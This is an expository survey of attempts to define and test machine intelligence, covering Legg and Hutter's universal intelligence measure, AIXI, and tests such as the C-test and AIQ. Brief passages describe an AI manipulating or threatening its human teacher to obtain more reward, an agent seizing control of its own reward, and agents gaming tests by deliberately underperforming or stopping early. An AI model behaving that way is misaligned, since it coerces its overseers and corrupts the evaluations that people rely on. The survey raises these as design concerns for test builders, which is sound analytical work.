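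Block's machine is a policy written as a table, like the impossible table for chess. If a conversation had 100 turns and just ten sensible remarks were possible at each, the table would need 10<sup>100</sup> entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block only needed the machine to be conceivable. A common reply is that any machine small enough to exist would have to generate its answers from something far more compact than a list, and that doing this well may be a large part of intelligence. The example still separates judging intelligence by behaviour alone from judging it by how the behaviour is produced. On Russell's definition, which counts only successful action, the table would be as intelligent as anyone who talked equally well.

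More recently, researchers have adapted methods from animal psychology to test machines. In 2019, a group from Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge launched the Animal-AI Olympics. Competitors trained agents in a simulated arena where green and yellow balls served as food. The organisers then gave the agents 900 tests that the competitors had not seen, including versions of the detour and hidden-food tasks. An agent never gets bored or full as an animal does, and it is trained to seek exactly what the tests score, so its failures do not reflect a lack of motivation. But it may still fail because it has not learned what the objects in the arena do, just as a finch may fail because it has never encountered clear plastic.

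In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 of the competition's agents with 52 children aged six to ten. The children and the agents did about equally well at simple navigation. The children were clearly better at making detours, finding food that had gone out of sight and working out where it was by ruling out the alternatives. Both groups did badly at using tools.

A 2024 study tested language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same arena. The models received pictures of the scene and typed commands to turn or move. They completed some of the tasks without special training, but children scored higher. Those models are now more than two years old, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The study also raised the familiar question of how context affects scores, because a model can locate the food correctly and still miscalculate how far a typed command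 will move it.

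## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, 2000 to 2007

Between 2000 and 2007, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind) developed a measure they called universal intelligence. It adds up the reward an agent can expect in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments. It is not limited to ranking people against each other, as IQ is, or to tasks its designers thought of, as a score in the Animal-AI arena is.

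Hutter's 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, proposed AIXI as the most intelligent agent and introduced a way of ranking agents, but not yet a numerical scale. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) counts one policy as at least as intelligent as another if it can expect at least as much reward after every possible history. This rule leaves many pairs of policies unranked, because each does better than the other after some histories. Legg and Hutter later derived a single number from this ordering, publishing a short description in 2005 and the full argument in 2007.

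### From ten definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter start from ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. Binet wrote of adapting oneself to circumstances, W. V. Bingham of solving new problems, and Robert Sternberg of skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life. In all ten, intelligence concerns how well an individual deals with something outside itself, which implies a goal. The definitions also stress learning, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combine these points into an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..."

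Legg and Hutter picked the ten definitions because they saw a similar perspective in them, which makes the agreement less impressive. Other definitions list abilities. One statement, signed by 52 experts, includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter treat such abilities as causes of success and define intelligence by the success itself, so an agent that succeeded through some ability humans lack would also count as intelligent. They reject Lewis Terman's definition, the ability to carry on abstract thinking, because it requires a further definition of abstract thinking.

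Legg and Hutter also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the adult can do more but the child adapts more quickly. They answer that intelligence lies in learning as fast as the problem allows. They argue that dealing with a hard problem at once depends on experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of solutions.

In Sternberg's version, each person sets their own goal, such as getting good grades or becoming a basketball player or a musician. The condensed sentence leaves open whose goals count, so the mathematical definition has to specify this.

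### Histories, agents and environments

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation o and a reward r, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action a. This produces a history,

o<sub>1</sub> r<sub>1</sub> a<sub>1</sub> o<sub>2</sub> r<sub>2</sub> a<sub>2</sub> o<sub>3</sub> r<sub>3</sub> a<sub>3</sub> …

The symbol π stands for the agent, or more exactly its policy. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. The set-up does not depend on how either works inside, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

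In each round of Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, the player guesses how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up 64% of the time, and an agent that keeps count will change its guess to two.

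It is less obvious how to add up rewards over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first has earned a total of about 90 and the second 36. Their totals are equal at cycle 640, and the second leads from then on.

A discount factor would settle which agent is better, but only by fixing how far ahead an agent should look. With γ = 0.95 an agent in effect plans about 20 cycles ahead, and for any such limit there is a task that requires looking further. Five moves are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter didn't want a different definition of intelligence for every γ. They considered multiplying the reward in cycle i by 1/i<sup>2</sup>, which makes an agent look ahead roughly as far as it has already lived. In the end they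 chose a simpler solution and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of an agent in an environment is then its expected total reward,

V(π, μ) = E(r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + r<sub>3</sub> + …) ≤ 1.

Each environment now determines how much early rewards count relative to later ones. Fast learners have an advantage in environments that give most of their reward early, and explorers have one when most of it comes late.

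### Which environments count, and how much

Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, as long as reward stays within the cap. They exclude the rest because some have no finite description, so nobody could run a test in them, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn. The included environments can still be random. For example, a very short program can compute the probabilities for a series of coin tosses, even though no program can predict a typical series.

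There are infinitely many such environments, so their weights cannot all be equal and still add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, and a tester who marks 58 wrong is preferring the simpler rule.

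Occam's razor can be the right principle to follow and still lead to disaster. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will say yes, and the questioner then shoots him. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and survived. Like the pedestrian under the cargo door, the intelligent player chose rationally. A good measure of intelligence should therefore reward use of the razor on average, even though it sometimes fails.

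Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, or K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string almost always has a high K, because there are only enough short programs to produce a tiny fraction of all long strings. To apply K to environments, Legg and Hutter number all the candidate environments in a list and use the K of each environment's number.

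The programs must run on a particular reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. Changing the reference machine increases any K by at most the length of a translation program, but Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the change can affect which of two agents scores higher.

A complex environment can be easy. It might have intricate rules but give the agent full reward whatever it does, so that every policy is optimal. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because Occam's razor applies to descriptions of the world, not to how hard it is to do well there.

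Each environment's weight is 2<sup>−K</sup>, so every extra bit of K halves the weight. An environment with K = 10 has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with K = 20 about a millionth.

### The formula and a small example

The universal intelligence of an agent π, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set. The sum stands for the "wide range of environments" in the informal definition, and V for the ability to achieve goals.

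Suppose there were only three environments, with K = 2, 3 and 5. Agent A does very well in the simplest one and badly in the others. Agent B does the reverse.

| K | Weight | Value of A | Value of B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | | 0.256 | 0.216 |

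A scores higher, although B does far better in two of the three environments and has the higher unweighted average, 0.70 against 0.43. Even if B earned the maximum of 1 in both of those environments, its score would rise only to 0.231. To catch up with A, B would have to improve in the simplest environment, from 0.3 to about 0.46.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a similar complaint about the full measure. It argues that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Each of the more complex environments does have negligible weight. Together they may matter more than this suggests, because each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight but can nearly double the number of environments.

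### How some simple agents rank

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent, but Legg and Hutter argue that it ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random gets a little reward, because some environments give reward whatever it does, but it misses every pattern. They consider it the least intelligent of the agents that aren't trying to do badly. An agent that understood the rewards and avoided them would score lower.

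IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. It gets high rewards in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

A very basic learner does better than either. It keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record of reward in the next cycle, and otherwise acts at random. Nearly every environment contains some regularity that this agent can use.

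However, it fails in an environment that gives a reward of 2<sup>−k</sup> in cycle k if the agent's action, up or down, differs from the one before. The agent should alternate, but the observation is always blank, so the table has only one line for "up" and one for "down", and neither includes the agent's previous action. A second learner, whose table covers the last two cycles, can learn to alternate.

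Both learners do badly in an environment modelled on a playground slide. At the bottom, an agent can rest, which gives a reward of 2<sup>−k−4</sup> in cycle k, or climb, which gives none. After climbing, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and sliding in cycle k gives a reward of 2<sup>−k</sup>. Over two cycles from cycle k, resting twice yields about 0.09 × 2<sup>−k</sup>, while climbing and sliding yields 0.5 × 2<sup>−k</sup>, more than five times as much. The learners consider only the next reward, so they rest except when a random action takes them up the steps. A planner that adds its estimates of the next two rewards will climb.

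Legg and Hutter therefore rank the planner first, then the two-cycle learner, then the basic learner, with Deep Blue and the random agent below all three. This order is plausible, but their argument for it is informal. A table that covers two cycles has more entries to fill, so it may take longer to become useful. In the alternating environment, less than a thousandth of the reward remains after ten cycles. Some environments could favour the shorter memory, so the ranking holds only if these don't outweigh the rest.

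Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to tell which of two more sophisticated agents scores higher. They don't know how humans would score. They suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind humans on this scale, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

### AIXI

AIXI has the highest possible score. It starts with every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It drops a program as soon as the history contradicts it. Using the programs that remain, it works through the tree of possible actions and responses, as Hay's optimal agent does, and takes the first action of the best plan. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for cycle k in one line:

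a<sub>k</sub> = argmax<sub>a<sub>k</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub></sub> [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

Here m is the last cycle of the agent's life and ℓ(q) is the length of program q. The final sum covers every program that, given the agent's actions, outputs both the history so far and the future under consideration. The other sums average over what the environment might send, and the maxima pick the best action at each step.

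For example, an agent might press a button twice, choosing left or right each time. In one environment, with Kolmogorov complexity K = 2, each left press gives a reward of 0.5. In another, with K = 3, each right press gives that reward instead.

| Policy | Value if left pays | Value if right pays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Right, then switch if it didn't pay | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
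| Left, then switch if it didn't pay | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |

In this small world AIXI would follow the last policy. It bets on the simpler hypothesis and gives it up when the evidence goes against it.

AIXI has the highest universal intelligence because of how Hutter constructed it. The measure is a weighted sum of an agent's values across all environments, and this sum equals the agent's value in a single environment that is a mixture of all the others. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines AIXI as the policy that is optimal in this mixture, and universal intelligence as the value a policy achieves there. AIXI's top score therefore follows directly from the definitions, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) says that AIXI gets the highest score "per definition".

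An agent with the best average reward can still fail in some environments. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads either to heaven, with a reward of 1 for ever, or to hell, with a reward of 0 for ever. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. Any agent that doesn't know which environment it is in must risk hell, and AIXI can only choose according to the weights it gives them. Hutter suggests that AIXI may be regarded as "optimal by construction", in the way that statisticians accept the best strategy for a gambling machine once they have agreed on a prior. This gives someone who rejects the weights no reason to accept that AIXI is optimal.

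No computer can run AIXI, because it depends on K, which cannot be computed. Finding the K of an object requires knowing whether any program shorter than the shortest one found so far will eventually produce it, but no general method can determine whether a running program will ever finish. One can run many programs side by side and lower the estimate whenever a shorter one produces the object, but there is no way to tell when the estimate is final.

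In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) identify two further obstacles. The agent may take either of two equally good actions, but determining that they are equal is hard. The usual definition of value over an unlimited future also assumes that the agent survives forever. As a result, no program can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on AIXI's choice. They show that with a different definition of value, a program can do this for an agent that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward, although nobody can tell when the guesses have settled.

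Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to length l and allows them time t. It is more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits, according to a modified version of his ranking. Its computing time grows as t × 2<sup>l</sup>, so a length limit of 100 bits multiplies t by about 10<sup>30</sup>.

### Where the goal sits

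The formula for Υ has no symbol for a goal. V counts reward, which comes from the environment. Schaul and colleagues state explicitly that an environment includes the rules for rewarding the agent as well as the rules for what happens after each action. On this view, if the delivery robot loses 0.3 points per minute in one case and 1 point per minute in another, the two cases are different environments, each with its own K, even though the roads are the same.

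In a narrow sense, every agent has the same fixed goal of maximizing reward. Legg and Hutter note that the goal is flexible in a broader sense, because an environment can reward winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else.

Legg and Hutter sum over environments to account for the fact that no fixed way of behaving suits every objective. The sum includes both the environment that rewards the agent for alternating its actions and one that rewards it for repeating its last action. An agent that always alternates gets every reward in the first and none in the second, but one that responds to its rewards can do well in both.

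Because the measure treats goals as part of environments, it also gives the goals weights. A goal that takes few bits to program, such as alternating between two actions, counts for more than a complicated one, such as getting parcels to their owners intact. Occam's razor is meant to justify the weights, but it concerns which descriptions of the world are likely to be true, and it is less clear that it should decide which goals matter. An agent has to infer the reward rule from experience, like everything else about its environment, so Occam's razor gives it a good reason to expect simple rules, but gives a tester a weaker reason to care most about them.

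Legg and Hutter saw that the arrangement was artificial. A game of chess can come with a rule for rewards, but the universe has no built-in rewards for particular agents. Something has to interpret events as good or bad. In people this happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain, so perhaps the reward should come from within the agent. But an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they suggest might be the equivalent of a human taking drugs. They accept that such control would make their framework meaningless.

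Legg and Hutter write that a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. They kept the goal system inside the environment because that was sufficient for their purposes. Separating it would make clear that somebody has to choose the goal. It would also raise the question of how to treat an agent with a different goal. Such an agent can score badly on their measure however capable it is, like Sternberg's musician in a school that rewards only good grades.

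Keeping the reward outside the agent doesn't fully protect the reward either. Hutter imagines AIXI controlling a humanoid robot whose reward comes partly from a teacher. He thinks people should study how it might behave before releasing it, including whether it might manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward.

### Lookup tables and computability

Legg and Hutter presented their work at several conferences before 2007 and replied to the criticisms they heard. Some people thought an equation obviously couldn't define intelligence. None gave a concrete reason, even when one of the two researchers chased a critic out of the conference centre and down the street to ask for one. Others said the work was obviously right and everyone knew it already, since it was little more than reinforcement learning. Legg and Hutter replied that nobody had previously put the pieces together this way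 or argued that the result deserved the name "intelligence".

Block's lookup table is a harder case. It gets the same score as a clever program that would choose the same actions, and Legg and Hutter accept this. If a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, they don't care whether it uses an ingenious algorithm or an absurdly large table. Understanding and consciousness likewise matter to them only if they affect performance. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't refute Block, because they use "intelligence" in a different sense from his, to mean how well a machine works.

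Another objection is that the real world may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense. Quantum computers may be faster at some tasks, but they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute eventually. If someone discovered an uncomputable process, the definition could use a broader model of computation. Even then, an agent that coped with computable environments would probably do well, since computable approximations describe everything in physics so far.

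The score is uncomputable because K is. Legg and Hutter respond by distinguishing a definition from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, though no test can check for every possible regularity. If randomness meant passing a fixed set of tests, anyone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, a definition of intelligence might be sound even if tests can only approximate it. This is a fair defence of the definition, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, admit that building a test from it is not straightforward.

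### Should efficiency count?

The AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence in 1995 as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. In 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter leave resources out of their definition, and argue that adding them is either superfluous or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources, the definition need not mention them. If a new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to say that the very powerful machines it made possible were not intelligent. They add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat learned and solved problems as well as a person, people would not consider it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

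Legg and Hutter do call intelligence per unit of computation a key goal for AI research. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) follows this approach, starting from their score but replacing the infinite sum with a finite set of weighted tasks and treating energy efficiency as a separate quantity. The original measure also directly rewards one kind of efficiency, since an agent that needs less experience to learn will usually earn more reward.

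The argument that resource limits are superfluous works better for real machines than for the formula, where the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. Under the formula, Russell's mail sorter could spend a century on each letter without penalty, because the next letter would not arrive until it had finished. Schaul and colleagues point out that two agents with the same behaviour get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation and so would never act. AIXI's top score depends on the formula ignoring computation.

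To account for resources, Schaul and colleagues prefer to give each agent a fixed amount of time and count the reward it earns within that limit. Dividing reward by the resources used could rank a random agent above a careful one. If a careful agent earns 0.9 in 100 seconds and one that presses buttons at random earns 0.1 in one second, the random agent earns over ten times as much per second. Using a fixed limit is close to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which includes the machine in the definition of the problem.

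In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) judges definitions by whether they match common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and stay simple. On those criteria, he still favours defining intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. *A General Theory of Intelligence* presents Legg and Hutter as representing the view that intelligence means optimisation, which makes a lack of knowledge and resources seem like a nuisance. It grants that scientists often simplify by taking problems one at a time, but argues that this is a mistake when the problems are aspects of a single problem.

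The two sides want the definition for different purposes. If the aim is to judge what an agent achieves, Legg and Hutter have good reason to ignore how much computation it uses, just as a chess result doesn't depend on how much electricity the winner used. Wang's point is stronger for someone designing an agent, because most of the design work is deciding what to compute and what to skip, and AIXI never has to skip anything.

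## Turning the measure into a test, 1998 to 2013

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, list the obstacles to using Legg and Hutter's score as a test. The score relies on the uncomputable K and on a choice of reference machine, it adds up infinitely many environments, and the agent may act forever in each one. A usable test needs a finite sample of environments, a time limit, a computable substitute for K and a specific reference machine, and each of these choices can affect which agents do well.

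### Letter series with a calculated difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had already built a test on algorithmic complexity in 1998, two years before Hutter proposed AIXI. In his C-test, developed with Minaya-Collado, a person sees a series of letters and supplies the next one, as in many IQ tests. Here are two of the items:

| Series | Complexity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
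| a, d, g, j, … | 9 | m |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | 12 | g |

The easier series moves forward three letters at a time. The harder one alternates between a series that runs backwards, wrapping from a to z (a, z, y, x), and one that moves forward two letters at a time (a, c, e, g).

The complexity figures use a measure devised by Leonid Levin and written Kt. It is a program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes, for whichever program makes this total smallest. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 20, and so does a 15-bit program that takes 32 steps. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because once a search has found a program with a total of 20, it can abandon any other program still running after 2<sup>20</sup> steps. The search is still very slow. Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant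 running more than 2 trillion programs.

Hernández-Orallo kept only series with no alternative pattern of similar complexity, to avoid items with more than one reasonable answer. People who took the test did worse on more complex items, and their scores correlated with their results on an ordinary IQ test. Hernández-Orallo (2015) calls these results preliminary in *C-tests revisited*. They are still striking, because he calculated each item's difficulty without any data about people, whereas psychometricians normally measure it by counting how many people fail the item.

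The test worked less well for machines. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a relatively simple program could score reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo reached the conclusion in the title of their 2012 paper, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, argues that a lookup table like Block's could not pass a test of prediction, because there are infinitely many series. But any actual test has a limited number of items, usually of a few familiar types, and a programmer can prepare for those. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues still take this approach in *SuperARC*, which uses compression and prediction to test today's leading AI models.

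Predicting letters also involves no exploration or planning, because the answer has no effect on what comes next. The C-test's measure of difficulty is hard to extend to environments that respond to the agent. The program that generates a letter series is also the solution, so one number describes the complexity of both, but a complex environment can have a simple solution. Hernández-Orallo therefore proposes grading an environment by the length of the shortest policy that does acceptably well in it. This is closer to what people mean by difficulty, but it requires searching through possible policies, which soon becomes impractical as they get longer.

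### A test that can stop at any time

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an interactive test meant for agents of any speed or intelligence. The tester could stop it at any time and get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test had run.

They did not want to draw environments at random using Legg and Hutter's weights, because the same few trivial ones would keep coming up. By their rough estimate, about 16 environments, those with a complexity of 4 bits or less, would have 95% of the weight. Many environments also reveal nothing about an agent, for instance because they give the same reward whatever it does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admit only environments with two properties:

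- **Reward-sensitive:** at every point, the agent still has choices that affect its total reward within a set number of steps. This excludes Hutter's heaven and hell. It also excludes draughts under the usual scoring, because a player can reach a position where every move loses. A tester could fix this by making a loss after 45 moves score better than a loss after 25.
- **Balanced:** rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random can expect an average of zero. If rewards were never negative, even a random agent could raise its total just by acting for longer.

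They measure an environment's complexity as the length of its program plus the logarithm of its slowest response time, so that the agent doesn't have to wait long for a reply. The test then runs as follows:

1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time slot to a microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment at about that level, let the agent act until the slot ends, and record its average reward, r.
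3. Multiply the level by 1 + r/2 and the time slot by 1.5, then go back to step 2.
4. When time runs out, average the recorded rewards to get the score.

An agent that averages 0.5 at level 8 moves up to level 10, and one that averages −0.5 moves down to level 6. The time slots grow quickly, passing one second after 35 environments and two minutes after 46. Even so, a short test strongly favours fast agents. Someone who needs a second to make a move would go through 46 environments in about four minutes but have no time to act in the first 35, so even with perfect play in the other 11, their score could not exceed 0.24. A tester who knows roughly how fast the agent is can start with a longer slot.

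Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also looked for ways an agent could cheat the test. If the level always moved by a fixed amount, an agent could earn 1 in an easy environment, then deliberately earn −0.01 in the next one to return to the easy level, and average about 0.5 indefinitely. Under their rule, an agent that has just earned 1 must score about −0.67 to return to its previous level, which lowers its average to 0.17. An agent could also act at random until it happened to be ahead and then stop. To prevent this, the test counts only the earliest actions of an agent that stops early. An agent that makes ten moves and stops 40% of the way through the slot is scored on its first four.

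### Twenty people and a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues from the same research group tested a simplified version without the adjustable levels and time slots. They gave the same tasks to people and to Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm from 1989. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Unlike the basic learner that Legg and Hutter described, it counts later rewards as well as the next one.

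The player moves between cells on a screen. Two other characters, Good and Evil, each repeat the same fixed sequence of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones. The player can see everything but isn't told which character is which. The researchers used neutral symbols for both, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have helped the people but not the program.

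The 20 participants were doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Each person played in seven environments, with 3 to 9 cells, and made 350 moves in total. Q-learning took 20 matching tests. The researchers had chosen its two main settings by trying 400 combinations in similar environments. Q-learning started afresh in each environment, while people could carry over what they had learned.

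On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages zero, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). With only 20 pairs of tests, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but judging from the published figures, any true advantage for people was probably no more than about 0.05. Both did worse when the sequence of moves was more complex, and the correlation between complexity and score was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

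Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had failed to put people and machines on a common scale. They mainly blamed the choice of environments. Favouring simple ones left little room for rich interaction, social skills or building on earlier knowledge, and Good and Evil never reacted to the player. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people.

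Both explanations are plausible, but they rely on knowing the right answer beforehand. One aim of Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), was to check whether the difference in scores matched the expected real difference. This is a sensible way to check a new instrument, and Binet's test gained credibility in a similar way, by predicting school results. But a test that researchers trust only when it agrees with their expectations can't settle which of two unfamiliar agents is more intelligent.

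### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original definition in their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, also from 2011. Their environments are random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. A BF program works on a row of cells that each hold a number. The symbols move a pointer left or right, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read input, write output, and begin or end a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random value, so environments could involve chance.

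To create an environment, the tester picks symbols at random until one ends the program. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so simple environments already count for more, and the score is a plain average over the sample. The tester doesn't have to compute any environment's complexity, and so knows the length of one program that produces the environment but not whether a shorter one exists.

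At each step the program receives the agent's latest and earlier actions as input. The first symbol of its output becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. Some programs would never respond, so Legg and Veness discard any that take more than 1,000 computation steps. About 90% of programs stay within this limit.

One more bit determines whether the signs of all the rewards are reversed. Legg and Veness run each program both ways. If a random agent can expect 30 points in one version, it can expect −30 in the other, so its AIQ is zero.

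They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs, but used fewer for the slowest one, MC-AIXI. Episodes lasted up to 100,000 steps, with no discounting of later rewards. At that length, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
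| Q(0) | Uses basic Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | Also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same, but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

This is the order that Legg and Veness expected. Scores fell in shorter episodes because the agents had less time to learn, but the order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, whose more elaborate model takes longer to learn. Attempts to modify it to score highly in short episodes as well were unsuccessful. Episode length therefore partly determines which agent is the most intelligent, much as it does for Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaners. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per move consistently raised its score. Letting it base its predictions on more history seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, though the margins of error were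 too wide to be sure.

Legg and Veness then made small changes to the reference machine. They varied the number of available symbols from 2 to 20, used more cells for observations, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the limit on computation. Some changes slowed learning, but the results were qualitatively the same. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the details of BF, but it can't show that a very different language would produce the same ranking, and some reference machines provably reverse it. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one basic machine.

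Seven years later, Vadinský (2018) repeated the tests in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*. The results matched the originals well for Freq and the three Q-learning agents, but not for MC-AIXI. Changing the number of possible observations again made no qualitative difference, but changing the number of possible actions seemed to matter, contrary to the original report. The gaps between agents were small, which Vadinský thought might mean that the test was not complex enough. Agents with many settings also need a long search for the best ones before they can be compared fairly. In a review published the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský still judged AIQ the most suitable practical test then available for artificial systems.

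### What a low score can mean

All the agents in the AIQ table except the random one were built to seek reward, so the differences between their scores reflect how well they learn to get it. Because of the bit that reverses the rewards, any agent whose actions don't depend on its rewards has an expected AIQ of zero, just as a random agent does. This is true even of an agent that is very good at making a particular symbol appear as its observation, if that is all it wants. It acts the same way whether or not the rewards are reversed, so its gains in one version cancel its losses in the other. An agent that tried to minimise its reward would get the negative of the score of an otherwise identical agent that tried to maximise it.

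A high AIQ is therefore good evidence of ability, at least in environments like those sampled, but an agent could score near zero either because it can't learn or because it doesn't care about the reward. Schaul and colleagues, who proposed a similar test based on randomly sampled games, explicitly assume that an intelligent agent's goal is to maximise reward, because they can't conceive of how to measure the intelligence of an agent with no goal-driven behaviour.

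They also noticed that if a test measured improvement, an agent could raise its score by playing badly on purpose at the start. In their design, the agent decides when to end its practice, and only what it earns afterwards counts. This removes the incentive to play badly at first for an agent aiming for a high score, but an agent aiming for a low one could still keep playing badly.

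## How the score depends on which environments count, 1997 to 2015

A universal intelligence score is a weighted sum over environments, so changing the weights can change the score of the same agent. Small changes to the BF language left the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient's ranking of agents much the same. But several theorems prove that unrestricted weights can put almost any agent near the top.

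### No free lunch

The oldest of these theorems is about optimisation, the search for the best of many candidate solutions. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that an algorithm's gains on one class of problems are offset by its losses on another.

In a small example, an agent can press a left or a right button, and each button gives a reward of 0 or 1. There are four possible reward tables: 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is the left button's reward. If all four are equally likely, each button gives 1 in two of them, so its expected reward is 0.5. Experience with one button doesn't help the agent predict the other. If it presses left and receives 1, the tables 10 and 11 remain equally likely, so the right button's expected reward is still 0.5.

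The result requires equal weights. If 00 and 11 each have a probability of 0.4, and 01 and 10 each have 0.1, a reward from the left button raises the expected reward from the right one to 0.8, so an agent can learn from its first press.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm never tries the same option twice. If the agent can repeat an option, it can do well even with equal weights by staying with a button that gives a reward and leaving one that doesn't. Over two presses, this earns 1.25 on average, while doing the opposite earns 0.75.

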